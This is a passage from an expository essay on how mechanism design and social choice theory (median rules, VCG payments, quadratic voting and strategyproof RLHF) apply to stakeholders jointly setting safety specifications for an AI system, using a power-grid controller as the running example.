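9(1 − p) + 36p > 12,

which means p > 1/9. So even a modest chance that power cuts are very harmful to the trust could justify a cautious rule. But that rule would give the same power to any other stakeholder that wanted an even stricter cap, however little it stood to lose. The rule under which only the trust can secure 2 hours alone is more targeted, and its cap of 2 hours would cost 20 in total when an hour costs the trust 10.

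Rules that treat participants equally also lead to disputes about who counts as a participant. If two of the operator's suppliers joined the consultation and shared the operator's ideal of 10 hours, the reports would be 1, 4, 10, 10 and 10. The median would rise from 4 to 10 hours, even though every report would be honest.

### Several requirements at once

Most specifications contain more than one requirement. Suppose the grid's specification also sets how many hours of warning customers get before a planned power cut. The trust wants a 1-hour cap and 12 hours' warning, the association wants 4 and 24, and the operator wants 10 and 2. The organisers can take the median of each requirement separately, which gives a 4-hour cap and 12 hours' warning, a combination nobody proposed. Designers could use the same method to combine reward parameters learned from different people's preference data.

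Handling each requirement by a separate strategyproof rule is strategyproof overall if preferences are separable, meaning that a stakeholder's preferences about one requirement don't depend on the level of another. Border and Jordan (1983) proved that a strategyproof rule for separable preferences must take this form if it always adopts an ideal that everyone shares.

Without separability, honesty may not be optimal. Suppose the trust wants 12 hours' warning with a 1-hour cap, but 20 hours' warning with a 4-hour cap, because longer cuts take more preparation. If it expects the cap to be 4 hours, it should report 20 hours' warning, which it will get because 20 lies between the others' reports of 2 and 24. Border and Jordan found that if the loss is a quadratic function of the distances from the ideal, and preferences may include even slight links between requirements, only dictatorial rules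 are strategyproof and respect unanimity.

Other requirements are clauses that the specification either includes or omits. For example, stakeholders might vote on whether

- the controller may never disconnect a hospital;
- a person must approve any power cut that affects more than 10,000 customers; and
- the operator must publish a record of every cut.

In *Voting by Committees*, Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou (1991) studied rules that give each clause its own list of winning coalitions. A clause passes if every member of at least one of its coalitions supports it. For example, the first clause might need only one supporter, the second might need the trust and one other party, and the third might need any two parties. They proved that when preferences are separable, these are exactly the strategyproof rules under which any combination of clauses can pass. A stakeholder's vote for a clause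 can only help that clause and has no effect on the others, so honest voting is best.

Stakeholders who vote on each clause separately can also miss agreements that would help them all. Suppose there are three stakeholders and three clauses, and each clause benefits a different stakeholder by 3 and harms the other two by 1 each. If everyone votes honestly, a majority rejects every clause. If all three clauses passed, each stakeholder would gain 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. They could get this by agreeing to vote for everything, so a group can gain by misreporting here even though no individual can.

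Letting a single supporter pass a clause would solve the problem here, but not in other cases. If each clause benefited its supporter by only 1, all three would still pass and everyone would end up worse off by 1. Barberà and his co-authors showed that with three or more clauses, only dictatorial rules in this family avoid every such loss.

### When requirements depend on one another

Physical limits can link requirements even when preferences do not. Suppose the grid needs at least one unit of safeguards in total, made up of batteries, generators and spare power lines. The trust's ideal is (1, 0, 0), the association's is (0, 1, 0) and the operator's is (0, 0, 1). Each ideal meets this minimum. But two of the three stakeholders want none of any given safeguard, so taking the median for each safeguard separately gives (0, 0, 0), which does not meet it.

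An upper limit can cause the opposite problem. If the budget covers two units and the ideals are (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), the medians are (1, 1, 1), which requires three units. Novikov also notes that separate medians may exceed a budget limit.

Repairing the result afterwards can bring back the incentive to lie. Suppose the organisers adopt (1, 0, 0) whenever the medians provide too little. An association that prefers spare lines to batteries then gains by reporting (0, 0, 1), because this matches the operator's report and becomes the median. If the specification must include exactly one of the three safeguards, and stakeholders may rank them in any order, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies again.

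Stronger assumptions can avoid this. In 2019 Rupert Freeman and three colleagues designed strategyproof rules for dividing a fixed budget. These rules move the phantoms for all the items together until the medians add up to the budget. With one unit of safeguards to divide, such a rule would give a third to each kind. Honesty is optimal if each stakeholder judges a division only by the sum of the differences between each item's share and the share they would ideally give it. Real safeguards may not fit this assumption, since a third of a power line may be useless.

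Similar links arise when stakeholders set conditions for authorising an AI system. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) proposes that stakeholders agree before development on metrics and binding thresholds that the finished system must meet. For example, stakeholders might allow a system that filters job applications only if its measured bias is low enough. The paper suggests choosing the metrics by multi-winner voting, which selects a fixed number of options, and setting the thresholds by median-based procedures, to limit the influence of outliers and strategic voting. It does not test these procedures, and it describes choosing metrics and thresholds together as an open problem.

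Choosing the metric first and its threshold second would not remove the incentive to misreport. Suppose the grid's stakeholders vote on whether to limit the average hours without power or the length of the longest cut, and then set the threshold by the median. The trust cares most about the longest cut, because its generators run for only 8 hours. But if it expects the others to set that threshold at 12 hours, it may do better to vote for the average, where it expects a threshold of 4 hours. The organisers would then not learn which metric matters most to a hospital.

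## Paying for influence with money or with a fixed budget of votes

Under median rules, stakeholders have no incentive to misreport their preferences, because the strength of those preferences doesn't affect the result. Organisers who want to take strength into account have to deter exaggeration, and the most direct way is to charge stakeholders for influence.

Suppose the grid's stakeholders must choose between a strict cap of 4 hours and a loose cap of 10. The hospital trust values the strict cap over the loose one by £5 million a year, and the households' association by £2 million. The operator values the loose cap over the strict one by £6 million. The strict cap is worth more in total, by £7 million to £6 million. But if the organisers just added up the reported values, the operator could report £20 million, and the trust could respond by reporting £50 million.

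### Charging each party for its effect on the others

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism also picks the option with the highest total reported value, then charges each party the amount by which its report leaves the others worse off.

Without the trust, the loose cap would win 6 to 2. The trust's report therefore leaves the other two parties worse off by a net 4, so the trust pays 4. Without the association, the loose cap would win 6 to 5, so the association pays 1. The operator pays nothing because its report doesn't change the result.

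If the operator claimed 8, the loose cap would win 8 to 7, but the operator would pay 7 for a cap worth 6 to it. If the trust claimed only 3, it would save its payment of 4 but lose a cap worth 5 to it. Claiming 50 would make no difference to the trust, because its payment depends only on the others' numbers and on which cap wins.

In general, let rⱼ(x) be the value that stakeholder j reports for option x, and let x* be the option with the highest total. Stakeholder i pays

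pᵢ = maxₓ Σⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼ(x) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼ(x*).

If its true value for x* is vᵢ(x*), its net benefit is

vᵢ(x*) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼ(x*) − maxₓ Σⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼ(x).

Stakeholder i cannot affect the last term. The first two terms add up to the total value of x*, counting i's true value. If i reports honestly, the rule maximises this total, so no other report can leave i better off, whatever the others report. Ausubel and Milgrom give this proof for auctions in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply here because outcomes include payments and everyone is assumed to prefer paying less.

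According to Ausubel and Milgrom, under weak assumptions VCG is the only auction in which bidders report their values, honesty is optimal, the outcome is always the most valuable one, and losing bidders neither pay nor receive money. Designers who want all these properties therefore have little choice of payment rule.

### Where the money goes

The organisers have now collected 5, and they cannot simply hand it back. If they split it equally, the operator's share is 1.67. If the operator reported 6.9 instead of 6, the strict cap would still win, but the trust would pay 4.9 and the association 1.9, raising the operator's share to 2.27.

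A cleverer refund wouldn't solve the problem completely. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved that no general rule can make honesty optimal, always choose the most valuable option and balance the budget. The grid's own numbers are enough to show why. Count the loose cap as worth 0 to everyone, so that the strict cap is worth 5 to the trust, 2 to the association and −6 to the operator. Let W be the total value of the cap chosen. As *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms* (2016) explains, every rule with the first two properties must be a Groves mechanism. Each party then pays some amount hᵢ, which depends only on the others' reports, minus the value of the chosen cap to the others. If the three payments add up to zero, then

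h₁ + h₂ + h₃ = 2W

for every combination of reports.

The equation cannot hold in all eight cases where each party reports either its true value or 0. To show this, we add up each side over the cases where an odd number of parties report their true values, and subtract the cases where an even number do. The left side comes to 0, because the trust's h₁ is the same whether the trust reports 5 or 0, and likewise for the other two parties. On the right, W is 5, 2 and 0 when one party alone reports its true value, and 1 when all three do, for a total of 8. In the other four cases, W is 7 when the trust and the association report their true values, and 0 otherwise. The right side is therefore 2 × (8 − 7) = 2.

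The money could go to a charity with no interest in the grid. If the organisers kept it, they would profit from disagreement, since nobody pays when everyone wants the same cap. Redistribution mechanisms return part of the money by basing each party's refund only on the others' reports. *Redistribution Mechanisms for Assignment of Heterogeneous Objects* (2014) notes that they cannot guarantee to return all of it. Another rule, studied by Green and Laffont, draws one party at random, ignores its report and gives it whatever the others pay. This balances the budget but can produce the wrong cap. In the grid example, the strict cap would win only if the draw excluded the operator, a one-in-three chance.

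This conflict matters less in large groups, according to *Efficiency and Budget Balance in General Quasi-linear Domains* (2016), but that is little help when a specification has only three stakeholders.

The budget can balance if honesty only has to be best on average. Under an expected-externality mechanism, each party pays for the average effect of its report on the others, rather than the actual effect. Suppose only the trust and the operator take part. The strict cap is worth either 1 or 5 to the trust, the loose cap is worth either 2 or 6 to the operator, and all four combinations are equally likely. By reporting 5 instead of 1, the trust makes the cap strict whenever the operator's value is 2. That costs the operator 1 on average, so the trust pays it 1. By reporting 6 instead of 2, the operator makes the cap loose whenever the trust's value is 5. That costs the trust 2.5 on average,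 so the operator pays it 2.5. The money stays between the two parties, and neither gains on average by lying. For example, a trust with a true value of 1 would pay 1 to get a strict cap half the time, which is worth only 0.5 to it.

These prices are right only if everyone shares the beliefs behind them. Suppose the trust's true value is 5, but it has learned that the operator's value is almost certainly 6. If the chance that the operator's value is 2 is now below a fifth, a strict cap is too unlikely to be worth paying 1 for, and the trust will report 1. In *Incentives and Incomplete Information*, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet therefore imposed a compatibility condition on the participants' beliefs. Organisers of a consultation would have to find out those beliefs, and the stakeholders might misreport them too.

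### Allies, poor stakeholders and catastrophes

VCG payments deter a participant from lying alone, but not two who lie together. Suppose the strict cap is really worth 2 to the trust and 1 to the association, while the loose cap is worth 6 to the operator. The loose cap should win by 6 to 3. If the two allies agree to report 15 and 12, the strict cap wins by 27 to 6, and neither ally pays anything, because the other's report would have been enough to beat the operator. Together they gain 3, and the operator loses 6. Neither ally has a reason to break the agreement, since exaggerating costs it nothing as long as the other does the same. Such an agreement would not work under Moulin's median rules.

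Ausubel and Milgrom describe the same weakness in auctions. In their example, one bidder will pay $2 billion for two radio licences but has no use for one alone. Two rivals each value a single licence at $0.5 billion. If both rivals bid $2 billion, they win a licence each and pay nothing. A single company could do the same by bidding under two names, and a network operator with a subsidiary could try it in a consultation. This weakness is one reason VCG is rare in practice, despite its theoretical attractions.

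Even without collusion, the mechanism measures what people will pay, which depends on how much money they have. If the trust can raise only £3 million, it can credibly report no more than 3, and the strict cap loses by 6 to 5. If it can raise and pay the £4 million it owes for winning, it can no longer spend that money on treating patients. The rule assumes that an extra pound is worth the same to every party, however much money it has and whatever happens.

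That assumption may be tolerable for a power cut of a few hours, but it is weak for catastrophic risk. No payment can compensate someone killed in an accident. People's wealth also limits what they will pay in advance to avoid the accident. A poor district might be unable to outbid a company that stood to profit from exposing it to a serious risk.

### Budgets of votes

The organisers could avoid some of these problems by giving every stakeholder the same number of points to spend. The points can measure how strongly stakeholders care only if spending them on one decision leaves fewer for another. If there is only one decision, unspent points are worthless, so each party puts all its points on its preferred cap, and the result is an ordinary majority vote.

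In *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005) turned this idea into a general method. In their first example, two people choose repeatedly between options a and b. On each occasion, a person's value for b over a is −2, −1, 1 or 2, with equal probability. If there were only one decision, anyone who preferred b would claim a value of 2. Over many decisions, the organisers require each person to claim each value exactly a quarter of the time. For each decision, they then choose the option with the higher total, tossing a coin to break ties.

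Suppose someone's true values on two of these decisions are 2 and 1. Claiming 2 gets them b with probability 7/8, and claiming 1 gets them b with probability 5/8. Claiming their true values gives them 2 × 7/8 + 1 × 5/8 = 2.375 on average, while swapping the claims gives them 2.125, so they do best to claim 2 on the decision they care about more.

The quota forces people to lie when their true values don't match it. If strong and weak preferences are equally likely, and each person must claim half of each, the quota forces false claims on a quarter of the decisions when there are two decisions, about 19 per cent when there are four and about 4 per cent when there are 100. Jackson and Sonnenschein proved that this proportion shrinks toward zero roughly as one over the square root of the number of decisions. With enough decisions, every equilibrium gives people close to the results they would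 get if everyone were honest, and coalitions gain almost nothing. The method works without money, and it can even overcome the Myerson–Satterthwaite conflict if the same two parties have many independent trades to make. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) "Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions"* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrected a bound in the original paper, but the main theorem still holds.

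The theorem assumes that a stakeholder's preferences are independent from one decision to the next, and that the organisers know how often each preference occurs. Both assumptions are doubtful for a hospital trust. The trust may care strongly about nearly every clause for the same reason, that its patients need electricity. If the organisers expected strong preferences half the time, the trust could report them on only half the clauses and would have to understate its needs on most of the rest. A national body setting caps for 100 regional grids would have enough decisions to link, but the trusts' preferences would probably be similar in all of them.

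Alessandra Casella's storable votes are simpler. Each voter receives one vote per decision and may save votes to use later. This can help in the earlier example, where a majority rejected three clauses, each worth 3 to one stakeholder and −1 to the other two. If each stakeholder has three votes and casts all of them for its own clause, every clause passes by 3 to 0 and everyone gains 1. No stakeholder can do better by changing only its own votes. One that moved two of its votes against another clause would still lose by 3 to 2.

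But the same voting pattern is an equilibrium if each clause benefits its supporter by only 1. Everyone then loses 1, whereas ordinary majority voting would have rejected all three clauses. Each stakeholder's votes show which clause it cares about most, but not whether it cares about that clause more than the other stakeholders do.

### Quadratic voting

Quadratic voting, which Steven Lalley and Glen Weyl analysed in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (2014), lets people buy votes, but v votes cost v². The tenth vote therefore costs far more than the first. Suppose a stakeholder values its preferred option by u, and an extra vote would change the result with probability p. It should keep buying until the cost of a little more voting power, 2v, equals the expected benefit, pu. This gives

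v = pu/2.

If p is the same for everyone, each stakeholder buys votes in proportion to how much it cares, and the option with the greater total value wins. No other pricing formula has this property. If every vote had the same price, a stakeholder for whom pu exceeded that price would want to keep buying votes for as long as p stayed the same.

Lalley and Weyl showed that p differs among voters in equilibrium, but in a large population it is nearly the same for most of them, and the results become efficient as the number of voters grows. Three stakeholders on a grid are too few to rely on this. If the association expects the trust to buy enough votes for both of them, it may buy none.

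To stop rich voters from buying elections, Eric Posner and Nicholas Stephanopoulos suggested giving everyone the same number of credits to divide among several yes-or-no votes. Suppose the trust has 100 credits, and extra votes are equally likely to matter on each of two clauses. If the trust values the clauses at 4 and 3, it should cast 8 votes on the first and 6 on the second, which use 64 and 36 credits. A stakeholder that values them at 40 and 30 would cast the same votes. As with storable votes, the votes show only how much a stakeholder cares about one clause relative to another. With a single clause, both stakeholders would use all their credits to cast 10 votes each, however much they cared.

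Georgescu, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting*, extended the credit version to elections with several possible winners and proved that voters may sometimes gain by supporting another option more strongly than their true favourite. They consider collusion an even greater concern. If two voters each care about a different project, each can buy 10 votes for it with 100 credits. If they instead agree to each spend 50 credits on each project, each project gets about 14 votes. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) identifies this gain, a factor of √2, in a blockchain funding programme. A voter can also gain votes by splitting credits among false identities, since 100 credits divided among four names buy 20 votes instead of 10.

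These weaknesses are hard to remove. *Optimization-friendly generic mechanisms without money* (2021) notes that when people vote without money, exact honesty conflicts with even fairly weak standards of efficiency, and collusion appears unavoidable. Some approximation may be acceptable for a long series of minor decisions. But a safety specification usually involves a few major decisions, and physical limits often link them, so stakeholders cannot value each clause separately.

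### Payment rules for language models

In *Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) propose using mechanism design to align AI systems with society. Their participants are self-interested AI agents, and the designer looks for rules under which agents pursuing their own goals produce what people want. They suggest training a neural network to find such rules. The network would be rewarded for achieving a chosen social value, such as fairness, and penalised according to how much each agent could gain by misreporting. The designer would set the size of the penalty according to how much misreporting they will tolerate in exchange for better outcomes. The paper contains no experiments, and Zhang, Bai and colleagues acknowledge that AI agents may not behave like the rational participants the theory assumes.

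Two other projects have tested payment rules on real language models. In Sun, Chen and colleagues' *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024), several groups, such as hospitals with different specialities, share the cost of adapting one model. Each group submits its size and a reward model, a function that scores possible responses. The provider trains the language model to maximise the groups' total expected reward, weighted by size, minus a penalty for departing too far from the original model.

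If the provider charges nothing, a group can usually gain by exaggerating its preferences. Suppose two groups of equal size disagree about two responses that the original model gives equally often, and each group's true scores are 1 for its favourite and 0.5 for the other. With a common form of the penalty, the two responses remain equally likely if both groups report honestly. If only one group lowers its 0.5 to 0, its favourite appears about 62 per cent of the time. Sun and colleagues proved that any group that prefers some responses to others, but gives every response a score above zero, can gain from some exaggeration of this kind, whatever the other groups report.

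The remedy is a VCG payment that treats the penalty as another participant's preference. Each group then does best by reporting both its scores and its size honestly. If processing errors shift each score by at most ε, a group of size w can gain at most 2wε by misreporting its scores. Calculating the exact payments takes a lot of computation because the provider has to retrain the model without each group in turn. Stopping the retraining early keeps honest reporting optimal but can make some payments negative. Reusing saved versions of the model from the main training run takes almost no extra computation, but no longer guarantees that honest reporting is optimal.

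The experiments used Llama 2, a language model from 2023, and pairs of groups with conflicting aims, such as harmlessness and humour. To save computation, the provider chose from a limited set of blended models. Groups could lie by inflating their size or exaggerating their disagreement with the other group. Both lies got them a model they preferred but raised their payments by more than the benefit, so honesty was the best option in every case. The experiments did not test collusion. The payment rule also relies on an objective that adds up the groups' benefits, so it does not cover training that aims to help the worst-off group.

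*Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, 2024) dealt with another weakness of VCG, which is that the proof that honesty is optimal requires the organisers to find the exact best option. This is computationally infeasible for a language model's reply and may be just as hard for the specification of a complex system. If the search finds only an approximately best option, a participant might gain by submitting a false report that steers it to a better one.

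The MOSAIC mechanism lets advertisers pay to influence a chatbot's replies. It generates a set of candidate replies and picks one at random, favouring those that the advertisers value and to which a reference model assigns high probability. The reference model stands for the user's interests. MOSAIC's payment formula makes honesty optimal for advertisers with any set of candidates, even a poor one. The experiment covered 50 questions with 25 random seeds each, and two advertisers competed over each question. When the model that wrote the candidates had descriptions of the advertisers, 20 candidates were enough to come close to the estimated optimum. Without the descriptions, extra candidates did not help the advertisers.

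Advertisers in these tests gained on average by taking part, but Soumalias and colleagues could not guarantee this in every case. They also point out that an advertiser that doesn't bid may still be harmed by a reply that others have shaped. A shared safety specification can likewise harm people who had no part in shaping it. Chatbot users do not bid, and their only protection is the weight that the platform gives to the reference model. Households without a seat in the grid consultation would similarly depend on the weight the organisers chose to give them.

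## Specifications learned from preference data

A hospital trust can name its ideal cap in hours, but it would find it much harder to write down how it weighs an extra hour's warning against a shorter power cut, or one long cut against several short ones. Developers of language models have a similar problem, which they usually address with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human labellers choose the better of two responses, and a computer infers what they value from many such choices. The organisers of the grid consultation could do the same with pairs of plans for handling a shortage.

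The standard tool for this inference is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each plan a score r and assumes that a labeller chooses plan A over plan B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If the scores are equal, the labeller is equally likely to choose either plan. The labeller chooses A about 62 per cent of the time if A's score is higher by 0.5, and about 88 per cent of the time if it is higher by 2. Training finds the scores that make the labellers' actual choices most likely, then adjusts the AI system to produce plans with high scores. To turn the scores into a formal specification, designers could require the controller's expected score to stay above a threshold.

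A labeller with no stake in the system has little reason to answer strategically, but the trust, the households' association and the network operator have one because their choices determine the scores, and the scores determine how the grid runs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point that incentives matter before anyone trains a model, since labellers may be strategic or ideologically motivated.

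### A hidden Borda count

Developers often pool labellers' choices and fit a single set of scores to them. In 2023 Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed that when labellers differ in ways the data do not record, this training acts like a Borda count. As a result, An and Du (2026) write in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, labellers who understand the rule may have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

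Suppose each stakeholder compares every pair of the grid's three caps. If all are honest, the 4-hour cap wins four of its six comparisons, the 1-hour cap wins three and the 10-hour cap wins two. These win counts are the caps' Borda points, and the fitted scores put the caps in the same order. The trust's earlier lie also works here. If it labels the pairs as though it ranked the caps 1, 10, 4, every cap wins three comparisons and the scores are equal.

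Whoever chooses the comparisons can also influence the result. Suppose the organisers add caps of 11, 12 and 13 hours, which the operator likes slightly less than 10 hours but more than 4. The trust and the association rank the new caps last. If everyone answers honestly, the 10-hour cap now wins 11 comparisons, the 4-hour cap 10 and the 1-hour cap 9. The operator could therefore get the 10-hour cap chosen by suggesting extra options that are nobody's first choice.

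The analogy with voting is imperfect because an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can produce endless different responses and may change while labelling continues.

### How one labeller can change the result

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied these incentives without using payments. In their model, k labellers each receive n pairs of plans that the organisers have chosen. A known function φ describes each plan by d numbers, called features, such as its reliability and its effect on bills. Labeller i's type θᵢ is a list of weights, one for each feature, and plan a is worth

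rᵢ(a) = θᵢ · φ(a),

the sum of its features multiplied by the labeller's weights. An honest labeller chooses between plans with the Bradley–Terry probabilities that these weights imply. A dishonest one chooses as though it had other weights. Each labeller cares about what the trained system does, and the designers want to maximise the labellers' average benefit.

The smallest example has two labellers and two plans. Labeller 1 cares only about the first feature, with weights (1, 0), and labeller 2 cares only about the second, with weights (0, 1). In this example, there are enough comparisons to estimate the weights exactly.

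| Plan | Features | Worth to labeller 1 | Worth to labeller 2 | Total if both are honest | Total if labeller 1 reports (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1/2, 1/2) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| b | (3/4, 0) | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

Honest labels lead the system to choose plan a. If labeller 1 pretends to dislike the second feature, the system switches to plan b, which raises labeller 1's payoff from 1/2 to 3/4 and leaves labeller 2 with nothing. The same lie also works when training maximises the benefit of the worst-off labeller. If labeller 2's weights are (1/2, 1/2), honest labels again lead to plan a, and reporting (1, −1) gets labeller 1 plan b.

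A single liar can do far more damage than this. Suppose five labellers weigh three features, and the system only accepts a list of weights if its length (the square root of the sum of the squares) is at most 1. Four labellers put a weight of 1/4 on the first feature and 0 on the others. The fifth cares only about the second feature. Nobody cares about the third, which might be the share of power cuts that begin exactly on the hour. Plan a has features of about (0.9999, 0, 0), and plan b has features of about (0, 0.01, 0.99995).

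With honest labels, plan a wins by 0.9999 to 0.01. If the fifth labeller claims to care only about the third feature, with a weight of 1, plan b wins by 0.99995 to 0.9999. The true total benefit falls from almost 1 to 0.01, all of which goes to the liar. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that the loss can be arbitrarily close to the whole benefit. Their example works only if the other labellers' preferences are mild compared with the strongest that the system accepts. If each of the four had a weight of 1, the lie would fail. A tighter limit on claimed intensity would therefore help here, but it would also prevent a hospital with extreme needs from reporting them in full.

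### Honest labels at the price of welfare

Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that no training method can guarantee both that labellers have no incentive to lie and that the result serves them well. With k labellers, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best achievable total in the worst case. For the grid's three stakeholders, that is at most a third.

The proof turns an election into a training problem. Each option has its own feature, equal to 1 for that option and 0 for all others, so labellers can attach any value to any option. A voter's favourite is worth 1, their second choice slightly less than 1, and every other option almost nothing. A strategyproof training method then yields a strategyproof voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, that rule either has a dictator or can choose only between two options.

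Suppose the method has a dictator, a person whose favourite option always wins. If that option is everyone else's last choice, and the dictator's second choice is everyone else's favourite, the method can pick an option with a total worth of 1 when another is worth almost k, where k is the number of people. If the method instead allows only two options to win, everyone might place almost no value on either.

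The paper extends the bound to methods that use chance, but this part of the proof has a gap. It assumes that every strategyproof lottery is a mixture of dictatorships and choices between two fixed options, whereas Gibbard's theorem also allows other rules that consult a single voter. The organisers could draw one labeller at random and toss a coin between that labeller's two favourite plans. Labellers do best by answering honestly under this rule. If three labellers have different favourites but share a second choice that is nearly as good, the rule achieves about two-thirds of the best possible total. This share drops to a third if the shared compromise is everyone's third choice and each labeller's two favourites are worthless to the others. The bound therefore still holds for this rule, but showing this requires a different example.

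Random dictatorship guarantees, on average, at least 1/k of the highest total value any plan could give the group, if no plan is worth less than zero to anyone. Each of the k labellers has a 1/k chance of getting the plan it values most, and no plan can give the group more than the sum of the labellers' values for their favourite plans.

### Taking the median of estimated weights

The 1/k bound covers training problems of every shape. To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues added an assumption about which plans are possible, and designed an algorithm called the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. (MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate.) It works as follows:

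1. For each labeller separately, find the weights that make that labeller's choices most likely.
2. Around each estimate, draw a region that probably contains the weights behind the labels. The region shrinks as the number of comparisons grows.
3. Take one list of weights from each labeller's region and compute the median for each feature. Repeat this for every possible selection to get a set of candidate medians.
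4. Score each policy by the candidate that makes it look worst.
5. Choose the policy with the highest of these pessimistic scores.

The added assumption is that the average feature values a policy can achieve fill a box, meaning the system can set each feature anywhere in its range regardless of the others. The best policy then maximizes each feature with a positive median weight and minimizes each with a negative one. With exact weights, this amounts to a majority vote on each feature, so exaggeration has no effect and honesty is optimal.

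With real labels, the weights are estimates, and a labeller with a small positive weight might appear to have a negative one. Exaggeration makes such an error less likely, so it can still pay a little. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gain from misreporting is no more than

C κᵢ √((d + log(k/δ))/n),

where C is a constant that the paper does not calculate, and κᵢ is larger when labeller i's comparisons reveal less about the policies the system might adopt. Halving this limit takes roughly four times as many comparisons. A labeller cannot alter κᵢ, which depends on the pairs and not on the answers. Ordinary guarantees for RLHF need data relevant only to the best policy, but a lie could steer the system toward any policy, so the comparisons have to cover them all.

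If everyone is honest, the average benefit falls short of the best possible by at most

C √(d log(k/δ)/k) + C k κ* √((d + log(k/δ))/n),

where κ* plays the role of κᵢ for the best policy alone. The same limit applies if labellers exaggerate in whatever way is always safe for them, since this only makes the signs of their weights clearer. The first term shrinks as labellers join. The second grows, so ten times as many labellers need about a hundred times as many comparisons each. For three stakeholders the first term is large, and the guarantee says little.

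The first term also assumes that the median weight is close to the average when there are many labellers. This is reasonable if opinions spread evenly around a centre. But suppose 30 per cent of labellers give a feature a weight of 10 and the rest give it −1. The average is 2.3, while the median stays at −1 however many labellers join. The algorithm would minimise a feature that the group as a whole should want to maximise. A minority that depends on electricity to stay alive could be in this position.

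The box assumption fits a power grid poorly, because reserve capacity costs money and no controller can offer both the greatest reliability and the lowest bills. Without a box, a labeller can gain by lying even if the algorithm knows everyone's reported weights exactly. Suppose the only plans are a and b from the table above, and three labellers have weights of (10, 4), (6, 10) and (6, 1). The medians are 6 and 4, so plan a beats plan b by 5 to 4.5. The first labeller prefers b, valuing it at 7.5 and a at 7. If the first labeller reports (10, 0), the second median falls to 1 and plan b wins by 4.5 to 3.5. The group's total value under the true weights then falls from 18.5 to 16.5.

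### Voting on the decisions themselves

The false report of (10, 0) works because the algorithm takes medians of weights, and a weight on one feature can affect a choice that involves several. The organisers could avoid this by putting the choices to a vote instead. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) analyses rules of this kind. It also assumes that people's values are weighted sums of known features, but it doesn't cover estimating the weights from noisy labels.

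In their model, the deployed system faces a stream of decisions, each between two options. For decision z, let α_z be the features of the first option minus those of the second. A system with parameters θ chooses the first option with probability σ(α_z · θ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Its impact is

ψ(θ) = E[α_z (σ(α_z · θ) − 1/2)],

averaged over the decisions it will face. The benefit to participant i, compared with tossing a coin for every decision, is θᵢ · ψ(θ). This one list of numbers therefore contains everything the designers need to know about how the system affects people's welfare.

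The possible impacts form a zonotope, a symmetrical solid with flat faces, built by adding together one line segment for each kind of decision. If half the controller's decisions affect only reliability, half affect only bills, and the stakes are the same in each, the shape is a square. If some decisions trade reliability against bills, it becomes a hexagon. The system with the greatest total benefit is the one whose impact lies furthest in the direction of people's average weights.

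In this space, a strategyproof rule works like a set of menus. The other participants' reports determine which impacts are on participant i's menu, and the rule always gives participant i its favourite item. Because participant i cannot change its own menu, it has no reason to misstate its preferences. Conversely, any strategyproof rule can be described this way, because the outcomes a participant can bring about by varying its report form a menu, and an honest report gets it the best of them. For example, if the grid's cap is the median of three reports and the other two are 4 and 10 hours, the trust's menu contains every cap from 4 to 10, and the rule gives it 4. This description does not show which combinations of menus are consistent with one another, and Wojtowicz and colleagues note that finding a full list of strategyproof rules of this kind is a long-standing open problem.

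One family of rules they did identify takes a vote on each decision. The rule uses each participant's weights to determine which option they prefer, but ignores how strongly they prefer it. Extra support for an option can never make the system less likely to choose it. In the two-labeller example, reporting (1, 0) or (1, −1) gives labeller 1 the same vote for plan b over plan a, so the lie changes nothing. With one honest report, a participant votes for the option they prefer in every decision.

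Random dictatorship belongs to this family. The chance of choosing an option equals the share of participants who prefer it, or a weighted share if the designers set weights in advance. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that a single model with one fixed set of parameters can give every participant the same average benefit as a lottery among separate models, one for each person. The single model's own randomness replaces the draw. If the target lies on the edge of the solid, as it does when everyone agrees about every decision, a single model can come as close to it as the designers like.

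Even with equal weights, the system would on average serve the grid's stakeholders as if the operator alone had made a third of the decisions. That may be acceptable when the system is choosing among actions already known to be safe, but not when it is deciding which actions are safe.

### When ordinary training rewards honesty

Wojtowicz and colleagues also found that ordinary pooled training is strategyproof if labellers always choose the option they prefer, the training decisions resemble the later ones, and the system picks options with the probabilities that the fitted scores imply. Each person then benefits as much as they would if the system answered each question the way a randomly drawn labeller would.

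This is consistent with the Borda result because the two describe different uses of the scores. Suppose the system later faces the same three pairs of caps equally often, and the 4-hour cap is worth 0.6 to the trust on a scale from 0 for 10 hours to 1 for 1 hour. If the system picks from each pair with the fitted probabilities, honest labels give the trust 0.60 on average, while the false order 1, 10, 4 gives it 0.53. The false order helps only if the system always adopts the cap with the highest score. The Borda result applies more as training pushes a system harder toward its top-scoring option.

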